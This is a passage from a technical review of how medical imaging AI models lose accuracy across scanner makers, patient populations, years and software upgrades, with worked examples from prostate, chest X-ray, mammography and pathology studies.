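$$A_{jk}=q_j+t_k-m_{jk},$$

where $q_j$ is the quality of the training set, $t_k$ is the ease of the test set, and $m_{jk}$ is the cost of a mismatch, equal to $m$ for different manufacturers and zero for the same one. The two networks' losses are then

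$$A_{11}-A_{12}=t_1-t_2+m,\qquad A_{22}-A_{21}=t_2-t_1+m.$$

Their average is $m$, because the differences in difficulty cancel.

In the prostate data, the network trained on Siemens images fell from an AUC of 0.791 to 0.505 on other manufacturers' images, which is no better than guessing. But those images may have been harder, since even the network trained on them reached only 0.692. Averaging the losses in both directions of the test reduces the loss from 0.29 to 0.16. That is still the largest in the table, but the loss for breast MRI is 0.03, less than for lung CT. MRI therefore has the largest loss only because of the prostate data, and the X-ray result also comes from one dataset. The breast MRI figures are also noisy, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.14 between runs.

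The results also don't show that CT models are safe from equipment changes. Zhao and colleagues' lung-cancer networks lost about 0.1 of AUC when only the reconstruction kernel changed from sharp to smooth. Dividing scans by manufacturer probably leaves a mixture of kernels in each group, which would hide such an effect. A loss between manufacturers can also have other causes. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so part of the loss on those scans may come from differences in the centres' patients or working methods.

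### Four collections of chest X-rays

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained the same type of network on each of four large chest X-ray collections and tested each trained network on all four. The collections were the NIH images, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. Each result was the average AUC over eight labels, including pneumonia, collapsed lung and "no finding".

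| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| PadChest | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

In every column, the network trained on the same collection did best. The NIH network's AUC was 0.15 lower on CheXpert than on NIH's own test images, while the CheXpert network's AUC was only 0.01 lower on NIH than on CheXpert. The CheXpert network did better on PadChest, the Spanish collection, than on its own test images. A developer who had tested it only on PadChest could have concluded that it transferred perfectly, although the network trained on PadChest did slightly better there.

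Averaging both directions, as with Guo and colleagues' results, gives a loss of about 0.04 between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and 0.06 to 0.08 for the other five pairs. In all four collections, programs extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports, but only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR shared labelling software. The NIH collection used a different program, and PadChest's reports were in Spanish. Annotation shift may therefore explain part of the larger losses, though CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR also had similar distributions of pixel brightness, which would make transfer between them easier.

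Poor labels weaken training as well as testing. Pooch and colleagues cite an estimate, based on visual inspection of the NIH images, that the labels were 10–30% less accurate than their makers had reported. They also had to merge many of PadChest's 174 findings to match the other collections' labels, and they counted every label marked "uncertain" in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as negative. PadChest's test set had only 33 images with a collapsed lung, so some of its results depend on very few patients. Having a radiologist relabel a sample from each collection by the same rules would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

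### Who the patients are

The patients differ as well. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same four collections and two others. Patients aged 80 or over account for 0.9% of the NIH images and 22.6% of the PadChest images.

A different mix of ages is enough to change a model's overall accuracy. For example, a network that finds 90% of cases in younger patients and 70% in older ones would have a sensitivity of 88% at a hospital where a tenth of the sick patients are old, and 82% at a second hospital where four-tenths are. Reporting results by age would show doctors that the mix of patients had changed and the network's ability had not. It would also show them that the network was already missing 30% of cases in older patients at the first hospital.

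A network may also detect which group a patient belongs to and use that as a cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT, including on images from other hospitals. Radiologists generally consider it impossible to tell a patient's race from a scan.

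The researchers then tested whether known differences between the groups could explain this.

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The networks could still easily predict race after Gichoya and colleagues removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, such as bone. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also succeeded on images filtered to keep only fine detail, in which people could no longer make out any anatomy. They could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so differences in equipment don't fully explain the results. The researchers could not identify the cue the networks were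 using.

A study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reached a different result. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer. Its experiments suggested that the networks had inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. Standard heart measurements barely vary with race, so both studies may be right about their own type of image.

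### Fairness at home and at a new site

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, with various diagnoses, training methods and settings, to find out whether networks use a patient's group in their diagnoses. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a network wrongly clears, and called the difference between two groups the fairness gap. The gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 could reach 30 percentage points. Networks whose features revealed the patient's group more clearly tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they report. This is consistent with the networks using the group as a shortcut, though a correlation can't prove it.

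Several training methods reduced the gap. One focuses on whichever group has the largest error. Another trains a second network to identify the group from the first network's features, and penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. For enlarged hearts, such methods closed a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest groups with little change in AUC. For the "no finding" label, however, fairer networks had larger differences in calibration between groups.

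These gains did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC at the hospitals that supplied their training data also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but the same was not consistently true of fairness. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, networks that were fairer at the training hospitals tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. For the combination of fluid around the lungs and age, however, the correlation was 0.98.

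Simple arithmetic explains how a fair network can become unfair. If $G$ is the gap between women and men and $\Delta$ is the change in each group's error rate after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}}=G_{\text{old}}+\Delta_{\text{women}}-\Delta_{\text{men}}.$$

On CheXpert, one network trained on that dataset wrongly labelled almost equal shares of ill women and ill men as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the network on CheXpert could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there. To find such a gap, a hospital would have to compare error rates for women and men among its own patients.

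Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a network for a new site when developers have no images from it. Networks whose features revealed the least about patients' demographic groups had, on average, smaller performance gaps between groups on outside datasets than networks chosen for a small gap on the original data. The comparison covered 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the evidence on race is more limited than readers might assume from that total.

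Hiding the patient's group from a network isn't always desirable either. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a network that ignored it would lose useful information. Yang and colleagues suggest matching a network's reliance on a characteristic like this to its true effect on the disease, which requires knowing that effect.

### The claim of a 10 to 25% loss

Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, reviewed 50 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Their abstract reports a performance loss of 10–25% on unseen populations, but the review contains no calculation of this figure and no table of losses to derive it from. The main text gives a different range, with a gap of "often" 5–20% in AUC or accuracy before any correction. It cites two studies for this range, one of them by three of the review's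 four authors.

Most of the 50 studies could not have contributed to such an estimate. By the review's quality check, only 19 fully tested their models on outside data or across different datasets, and another four did so partly. These numbers are approximate, because the counts for that question add up to 52. The review's summary of results mostly lists improvements from various corrections. One of the few entries with both an internal and an external result is a chest X-ray model whose AUC fell from 78.07% to 71.43%, a loss of 6.6 points, or 8.5% in relative terms. Both figures are below the range in the abstract.

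It is also unclear what the percentages measure. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% is a loss of 10 percentage points, or 12.5% in relative terms, and neither figure can be meaningfully averaged with a change in AUC. The "populations" were often collections from different countries that differed in scanners and labelling methods as well as patients. The range is best treated as the reviewers' impression of a varied literature, and it can't support a prediction that a model will lose 10–25% of its accuracy when the patients change.

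Nearly 80% of the studies in the review used the NIH images, CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR as their main source, and public collections include few African or South American patients. Musa and colleagues note that patients in poorer regions often reach hospital with more advanced disease, so manifestation shift may matter more there than when a model moves between American hospitals.

### Mammography models that kept their accuracy

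Some models have transferred well. The largest such test is *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), which covered 275,900 screening cases from 177,882 women in Britain and Hungary. In both countries, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion, called arbitration, often settles disagreements. The researchers simulated replacing the second reader with Mia, a commercial AI system, and compared the results with the original decisions.

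For all four manufacturers' machines, reading with Mia was non-inferior to reading by two people on recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. "Non-inferior" meant that the researchers could rule out a relative loss of 10% or more. Disagreements needing arbitration would have risen from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, but the researchers estimated that the staff's reading work would still have fallen by 30–45%.

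This result is weaker evidence of Mia's accuracy than it seems. When Mia agreed with the first reader, the simulation used that reader's decision. When they disagreed, it used the original arbitration or, if there had been none, the second reader's decision, which in those cases matched the first reader's. Every final decision was therefore one that a human had made. The first readers alone had flagged 90.3% of the cancers found at screening, so software that always copied them would have come close to passing the test for cancer detection. The method also hid most of Mia's successes on cancers that had come to light between screenings. Mia flagged 111 of these, but the simulation counted only 27 as detected.

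Mia's results when it read mammograms alone are better evidence, because its makers had set its thresholds in advance using other women's mammograms. Across the three British centres, which used Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, sensitivity ranged from 76.9% to 79.9% and specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. In Hungary, which used IMS Giotto machines, sensitivity was 85.7% and specificity was 96.1%. The Hungarian sensitivity may be higher partly because women there are screened every two years instead of three, which leaves less time for a missed cancer to appear before the next screening.

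Each centre supplied images from only one manufacturer, so here too the machine and the patients changed together. The simpler explanation for the results is that Mia's thresholds suited all three makes. Easier patients could have cancelled out a harmful scanner effect, but this would have had to happen by coincidence at several centres, with nearly the same result in all three British ones. The mammography system described earlier missed a larger share of cancers on one maker's machines than on another's, so Mia's success doesn't guarantee that other AI products will work equally well across makes.

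In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a different task, estimating from a normal mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer later. They used 112,621 mammograms taken in the east of England between 2014 and 2017, at one screening site with Philips machines and another with GE machines. Over at least five years of follow-up, 1,225 of the women developed cancer. An agreement with the companies kept the models' names out of the results.

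| Model | AUC, Philips | AUC, GE |
|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DL-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| DL-3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Only DL-3's performance clearly differed between the two imaging systems ($p<0.001$). Its AUC was 0.06 lower on Philips images, which cut its advantage over guessing by a third. Performance among the other three depended more on the model than on the imaging system.

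These results give little information about fixed thresholds, because Rothwell and colleagues counted how many future cancers were among the highest 4% or 14% of scores. Within one manufacturer's images, neither that count nor the AUC would change if every score rose by the same amount. The study also excluded examinations with non-standard views and women with implants, and ethnicity was known for fewer than 30% of the women.

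The researchers also recorded mammograms that the models could not process. On the first attempt, one model failed on 1,121 and another on only two. Some fixes involved changing or removing entries in the image headers. Accuracy calculated only from successfully processed images would not reflect these failures, although a hospital would notice them at once.

One of the four models was Mirai, an academic model trained on about 210,000 mammograms from Hologic machines in Boston. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested it on Mexican women, using the C-index, which resembles the AUC but accounts for when each cancer appears. The C-index was 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines, but the confidence intervals, 0.5–0.7 and 0.4–0.7, overlap too much to show whether changing machines reduced accuracy.

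A clinic can also adjust the cut-off of a model developed elsewhere before relying on it. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers first ran the Mirai model on 114,229 past mammograms from their own site and set the cut-off to select the highest 10% of scores.

These gaps between places don't measure how fast accuracy declines over time. The Mia study used images from 2009 to 2019, but its main results combine all the years, which could hide a period of poor performance after a software upgrade like the one in Aberdeen.

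## Models trained on old scans and tested on later years

Researchers can use a hospital's old records to find out how a model from ten years ago would have performed since then, which they can't yet do for today's model on future scans. They train a network on scans from the early years, freeze its parameters, and score it on each later year as if the hospital had been using it. The results vary. In Dallas, a network's outlines of the prostate got worse after a few years, while in Ontario a network's average score on chest X-rays barely changed even when COVID-19 arrived.

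### How to tell an outdated model from a harder year

Let $A(t,s)$ be the accuracy, in year $s$, of a network trained on data up to year $t$. The simplest replay fixes $t$ and tracks $A(t,s)$ as $s$ increases. As in tests across scanner makers, accuracy may fall only because the test cases are harder. Suppose a network trained on data up to 2011 has an AUC of 0.90 in 2012 and 0.86 in 2018. If a network trained on data up to 2017 has an AUC of 0.87 in 2018, then outdated training accounts for about 0.01 of the older network's fall and harder cases for the other 0.03.

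Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, introduced EMDOT, a framework that makes this comparison for many possible release dates. They applied it to six sources of medical data, of which only MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, contains images. They used 376,204 of its chest X-rays, from 2010 to 2018. For each release year from 2013 on, they trained a network to recognise 14 labels, using either the four most recent years or the whole history, and tested it on that year and every later one. This gave six release years and 21 tests for each way of choosing the training data. Because the whole history also contains more images, they repeated the comparison with it cut down to the size of the four-year set.

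Most published accuracy figures come from a random split, which puts images from every year into both the training set and the test set. Zhou and colleagues found that, on several of their datasets, such splits overestimated how accurate models would be after release. They also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health had taken time into account in its tests, possibly because hospitals often remove dates when they make patient data public.

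Even the Boston collection dates each image only to within a three-year range, and the researchers used the midpoint as the year. A sudden loss of accuracy could look like a gradual one spread over about three years, so yearly curves from this collection can't show whether a decline was gradual.

The curves also show a weighted average of 14 AUCs, in which common findings count more. If a network has an AUC of 0.90 for one finding and 0.70 for another, and the two are equally common, the average is 0.80. If the mix changes to 70:30 in favour of the first finding and the weights follow it, the average rises to 0.84, although the network is no better at recognising either.

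One advantage of a replay over records from actual use is that the doctors drew their outlines without seeing the model's. When a doctor corrects a model's outline instead of drawing a new one, the final outline tends to resemble the model's, which raises the Dice score.

### Ten years of prostate outlines in Dallas

Before radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a doctor outlines the prostate and nearby organs on a CT scan so that the beams hit the prostate and largely spare the rectum and bladder. In *Performance Deterioration of Deep Learning Models after Clinical Deployment*, Wang, Dohopolski and colleagues (2022) studied this task using scans from 1,328 patients treated at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas between January 2006 and August 2022. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network for outlining, on patients from 2006 to 2011 and compared its outlines with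 the doctors' for patients from 2012 to 2022.

The network outlined the prostate, rectum and bladder best from 2012 to 2014. After 2015, its prostate and rectum outlines became notably worse, while its bladder outlines stayed about as good.

In a smaller study, *An Initial Longitudinal Performance Analysis*, the same team (Wang, Dohopolski and colleagues, 2022) developed a network on 149 patients from 2006 to 2011 and tested it on 758 from 2012 to 2021. To measure the size of these changes, they smoothed the Dice scores with a moving average and took the difference between its highest and lowest points.

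| Organ | Gap in average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.063 |
| Femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones) | 0.056 |
| Rectum | 0.032 |
| Bladder | 0.010 |

To see what such a gap means, imagine the prostate as a ball with a radius of 20 millimetres. If the doctor's outline lies 1 millimetre outside the network's all the way round, the Dice score is

$$\frac{2\times 20^3}{20^3+21^3}\approx 0.93,$$

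which is 0.07 below perfect agreement. The prostate gap is thus roughly what a 1-millimetre difference in every direction would produce. For a bladder with a radius of 35 millimetres, the same millimetre costs only 0.04. Size can explain part of the difference between the two organs, but the prostate gap was six times the bladder gap.

Chance also contributes to the gap between the best and worst points. If each point averages 30 patients, the 758 patients make about 25 separate groups. If Dice scores also vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 0.036 even if nothing had changed. On these assumptions, the prostate gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but the rectum gap could be. The larger study, which compared whole periods using a rank test, provides better evidence on the rectum. The test puts all the patients'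 scores in order and checks whether those from one period tend to rank lower.

The network's scores fell by 0.063 over ten years, an average of about 0.006 a year. The decline was not steady, and the scores went up and down a good deal. A hospital that checked the network at the end of 2014 would have seen three good years and no sign of the later decline.

### New treatments and different outlines

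Wang and colleagues looked for causes by fitting a linear regression, which estimates how the Dice score varies with each factor when the others stay the same. The table lists the main factors they found and the kind of shift each one represents.

| Factor | Kind of shift | Organs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogel spacers | Manifestation | Prostate, rectum |
| Doctors' outlining styles | Annotation | Prostate, rectum |
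| Use of MRI to guide the outline | Annotation | Prostate |
| Thickness of the CT slices | Acquisition | Prostate, rectum |
| Contrast agent injected into a vein | Acquisition | Prostate, bladder |

A factor causes a decline only if it affects the score and becomes more or less common. If it changes a patient's score by $\beta$, and the share of patients with it changes by $\Delta p$, the average score changes by $\beta\,\Delta p$. For example, if spacers lowered a patient's Dice score by 0.05 and their use rose from zero to 60% of patients, the average would fall by 0.03. Contrast agent was the main influence on the bladder outlines, yet their average quality stayed stable. Doctors may have used contrast about as often in later years as before, or its effect may have been small.

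A hydrogel spacer is an absorbable gel that doctors inject between the prostate and the rectum to move the rectum away from the highest radiation dose. The cancer is the same, but its treatment has changed the anatomy in the scan, which makes this a manifestation shift. In the strict causal scheme, however, it would count as a change in $P(Z)$, the patients' anatomy, because the label is the outline and not the disease.

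The original spacer gel looks like ordinary tissue on CT. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Auto-Contouring Model Performs Well for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes a model that the hospital developed on 135 patients with this gel and tested on 24 others. The Dice score for the spacer was 0.52, and the errors spread to the prostate and rectum next to it. The model failed because the edge of the gel wasn't visible in the scan, even though the training data included plenty of such patients.

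A newer gel contains iodine, which shows up on CT. With this gel, a second model developed on the same 135 patients reached a Dice score of 0.84 for the spacer, and its outlines needed little or no editing in 59 of 64 patients. The software company had also refined the model, so the new gel may not explain all of the improvement.

Massachusetts General Hospital began using the original gel in 2017 and the visible one in 2020. A network released there in 2012 would have first processed scans with spacers in its sixth year, and scans with a second kind three years later. The date when the Dallas network began to decline therefore can't be used to predict when networks elsewhere will decline, because the timing depends on when local doctors changed their practice.

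Spacers have also caused trouble for commercial software. In *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models*, a vendor's model did significantly worse than a locally trained one when a spacer was present. In June 2026, *Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* described a test of a commercial product on patients whose spacers were invisible on CT. The doctors had to draw the reference outline on an MRI and transfer it to the CT by aligning the two scans. Any misalignment looks like a software error, so even a perfect outline could get a low score.

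If a new doctor draws the prostate 1 millimetre wider than a colleague did, this annotation shift can lower the Dice score by about 0.07, as in the example of the ball. Conventions also differ in larger ways. The vendor's model in the comparison above outlined the femoral heads further down the leg than the clinic's doctors did, and it included the anal canal with the rectum.

The femoral heads may be the best sign of annotation shift in Dallas. Bone is easy to see on CT and a spacer doesn't touch it, so the gap of 0.056 probably comes largely from where the doctors stopped drawing, though slice thickness may also have contributed. MRI guidance causes a different kind of mismatch, because the doctor uses an image that the network never receives. Two patients with identical CT scans could then have different correct outlines, and no network given only the CT scan could match both.

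A lower Dice score doesn't always mean worse treatment. *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021) simulated radiotherapy after prostate surgery, with the treatment area outlined in different doctors' styles. The doses to the bladder and rectum varied with the style, but the maximum dose stayed within the limits for all but one patient. A network whose outlines don't match a new doctor's style may therefore still lead to a safe plan. Its Dice score can be as low as that of a network that gets the anatomy wrong by labelling invisible gel as part of the rectum or prostate.

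The regression can't fully separate these causes either. Spacers, MRI guidance and new scan settings may have reached the clinic at about the same time and in the same patients. If so, the estimate for each depends partly on how the regression divides their combined effect among them. The study does show that a network can lose accuracy within a few years at the hospital where it was trained.

### Chest X-rays in Ontario when COVID-19 arrived

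*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, published in 2024, examined whether COVID-19 reduced the accuracy of a network trained before the disease existed. It used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. The network predicted 14 findings, and its average AUC stayed about the same through the first wave of infections. However, a statistical test detected changes in the images when the disease arrived and, after a delay, when the first wave ended.

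The test needs no diagnoses. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the researchers add the diagnostic network's own outputs. They then compare old and new images using the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $k(x,y)$ measure how similar two images are on these numbers, let $x$ and $x'$ be old images, and let $y$ and $y'$ be new ones. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

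where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all such pairs. If the old and new images follow the same distribution, an old image resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is zero. The more the two sets differ, the larger it gets.

The average AUC can hide a change. With 14 findings, a fall from 0.85 to 0.71 in one of them lowers the average by only 0.01, and a rise in another can cancel it. Averaging across patients can also hide a change. If sensitivity falls by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 5% of patients with the disease, overall sensitivity falls by 1 point.

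A network trained on a fixed list of findings also cannot identify a new disease. It may label the haze in an infected lung as another finding or label the lung as normal. Doctors who rely on the network could then miss the new disease even if its AUC for the old findings stays high.

The researchers increased the share of X-rays from one hospital site to test the effect of averaging. Scores averaged over all findings, including AUC and sensitivity, changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were the most likely to change. A hospital would learn more by tracking each disease separately than by tracking a single overall score, though the separate scores are based on fewer cases and vary more by chance.

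The network may also have stayed as accurate as the stable AUC suggests, since images can change without affecting accuracy. We can't tell from the Ontario results whether the network worked well for the infected patients.

### Why it took thousands of images

In further experiments, the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients and compared sets of 4,000 old and 4,000 new images. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but increases in patients aged 65 or over, or in inpatients, had to reach 30% before the result was significant. The researchers could not explain this pattern. They first suspected that changes in rarer groups are easier to detect, since the younger patients made up 6% of the total and the older ones 62%, but changes in inpatients, at 57%, were easier to detect than changes in outpatients, at 19%.

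The $p$-value depended heavily on the number of images. When the researchers increased the share of men, samples of 500 images never gave a $p$-value below 0.1, however large the increase. With 4,000 images, the $p$-value fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%.

A simpler test explains the need for large samples. Suppose some image feature has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and its average differs by $\delta$ between the old and new patients. With $n$ images in each set, the expected difference, in standard errors, is

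$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this gives 1.6 for 500 images and 4.5 for 4,000. The value must be at least about 2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a test on 500 images would usually miss the change and one on 4,000 would almost always detect it. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many images. Detection is harder in the real test, because it compares many features at once and most of them are unrelated to the change.

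A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day needs 80 days to collect 4,000. A sudden change could affect thousands of patients before the test had enough images to detect it. Testing at shorter intervals brings more false alarms. The Ontario researchers did not correct their $p$-values for repeated testing, and at a threshold of 0.05, when nothing has changed, about one test in twenty still gives an alarm.

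### A new model on old tissue samples

Some of the longest imaging series come from pathology archives, because laboratories keep glass slides for decades. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) tested GleasonAI, a network trained on other samples to grade prostate cancer, on 10,366 biopsy samples collected from 1,028 Swedish patients between 1998 and 2015. This test reversed the time order by applying a new model to old slides.

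Ji and colleagues measured its agreement with a pathologist by the quadratic-weighted kappa. Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of samples that the network puts in grade $i$ and the pathologist in grade $j$, and let $E_{ij}$ be the number expected if the two graded independently. Then

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

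The kappa was 0.86 overall. It was 0.83 for samples from 1998 to 2001 and 0.87 for those from 2012 to 2015, with overlapping confidence intervals. The regional mix of samples could have differed between periods, so the researchers also looked at the Malmö area alone. There, the kappa was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 in three successive periods between 1998 and 2013, with no trend.

This is good evidence that the network can cope with old tissue, but much weaker evidence that a network would have stayed accurate in a hospital over those 17 years, because the study removed several changes a hospital would have faced. The researchers scanned the slides with modern equipment and balanced the mix of grades between periods, and one pathologist graded nearly all the slides by the 2014 rules. In Dallas, by contrast, scan settings and doctors' outlining habits could change from year to year, and both affected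 the score. The Swedish study also left out material of insufficient quality, which may have included some of the most degraded slides.

Including benign samples also makes the agreement look better. Among cancerous samples alone, kappa was about 0.7, still within the range pathologists commonly reach with each other.

Other networks were less stable on the old slides. Ji and colleagues used two foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, as fixed feature extractors and trained the same kind of grading module on top, with the same training data as GleasonAI. For both models, agreement with the pathologist fell as the samples got older. The comparison was exploratory, but it fits the earlier evidence that networks with similar accuracy can differ in their sensitivity to stains and scanners. The oldest slides had been prepared by older methods and had also had the most time to fade. The study can't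 separate these two effects, and only the change in preparation methods would matter to a hospital that reads fresh slides.

Schelb and Wang also report stable results for prostate MRI in *Simulated clinical deployment of fully automatic deep learning*. A U-Net performed about as well as radiologists when they applied it as if it were in clinical use, and they adjusted its calibration over time to keep it in line with the radiologists' assessments. The result supports using an old network with regular adjustment, but it doesn't show how the same network would have performed with a fixed threshold.

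### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Vela and colleagues (2022) tested 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields and found degradation in 91% of them. This figure is often quoted in discussions of AI degradation, but *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The paper describes decline over time as a risk rather than inevitable.

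The same caution applies to radiology. Combinations that share a dataset also share whatever changed in it, so 128 combinations provide less evidence than 128 separate trials would. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records suddenly lost accuracy around the time the hospital changed its record system in 2008. A new record system would not have affected a network that reads only images, though new imaging software could affect one just as suddenly.

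The percentage also doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost or when. A model that loses a little accuracy counts the same as one that becomes useless, but a hospital planning its checks needs to know which to expect and how soon. The few imaging series with these details differ too much to support a single rate of decline.

| Series | Time span of the test | Onset of decline | Size | Main suspected causes |
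|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, prostate outlines (Wang and colleagues) | 2012–2022, after training on 2006–2011 | After 2015 | Dice gap of 0.063 in the smaller analysis, to 2021 | Outlining styles, spacers, slice thickness, MRI guidance, contrast agent |
| Dallas, rectum outlines | Same | After 2015 | Dice gap of 0.032 in the smaller analysis | Slice thickness, outlining styles, spacers |
| Dallas, bladder outlines | Same | None seen | Dice gap of 0.010 in the smaller analysis | Contrast agent affected single outlines but not the trend |
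| Ontario, chest X-rays (*Empirical data drift detection experiments*) | Before and after COVID-19 emerged in 2020 | None in average AUC | No meaningful change | New disease changed the images |
| Sweden, prostate samples, GleasonAI (Ji and colleagues) | Samples from 1998–2015, read by a new model | No clear trend | Kappa of 0.83 on the oldest samples and 0.87 on the newest | Possibly older preparation or fading |
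| Sweden, same samples, UNI and Virchow2 | Same | Worse with the age of the sample | Progressively lower kappa | Older preparation or fading |

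## Records from routine hospital service

Testing a model on archived scans shows how accurate it is on images from different years, but misses much of what happens in a working hospital. An engineer may upgrade a machine, a technician may rename a type of scan, or a server may stop sending images to the software. To study such events, researchers run a model on every image from a period of routine service, or keep logs while doctors use it. In the published records, problems often start suddenly.

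### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The Aberdeen study, published in 2023, tested Mia, the commercial mammography system that had kept its accuracy across four makes of machine in Britain and Hungary. The researchers ran version 2.0.1 on three years of routine screening in north-east Scotland, from April 2016 to March 2019. They excluded 3.9% of the examinations, as the manufacturer recommended, which left 55,916. The screening service had found cancer in 450 of these. The study was retrospective, so Mia's results did not affect any woman's care.

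Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its preset threshold was 0.1117. The AUC was 0.95, but at this threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled. Only one in 61 of the women Mia flagged had a cancer that the service found at screening. The company had tested Mia on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, but not on the Selenia Dimensions, which Aberdeen used for all five of its units.

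The company then used 16,204 examinations to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for Aberdeen. At this threshold, the share of women recalled each month jumped on four of the five machines, at different times. The image headers showed that the jumps coincided with upgrades of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout, and Mia did not change.

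| Share of women recalled each month | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The different dates are strong evidence that the upgrade raised Mia's scores, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. Such a change would probably have affected the human readers too, but their sensitivity and specificity barely changed. The upgrade included several enhancements that could alter the images, and the researchers did not determine which of them raised the scores.

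The upgrade alone can't explain Mia's recall rate of 47.7%, although *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), by the Royal College of Radiologists, describes the case as if the upgrade had pushed the rate to nearly 50% while the hospital was using Mia. The rate covers both software versions, and only 10,256 of the examinations came after the upgrade. Even if Mia had flagged all of these, it must also have flagged at least 16,415 of the 45,660 earlier ones, or 36%. The preset threshold was therefore unsuitable for Aberdeen from the start, and a hospital that had corrected it before installing Mia would still have had to correct it again after the upgrade.

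The company set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new. The images taken after the upgrade included few cancers, so the researchers supplied images of another 35 from one of the machines. They then tested the thresholds on 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set them.

| | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers found | Specificity |
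|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 of 303 (98.3%) | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 of 303 (91.4%) | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 of 303 (86.1%) | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 more of the cancers. It would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and chance could explain its higher sensitivity ($p=0.067$). The share of women recalled still varied from 11.9% to 15.5% between machines of the same model. Mia would have flagged 47 of 138 cancers found between screenings, although flagging 13% of women at random would have caught about 18 of them.

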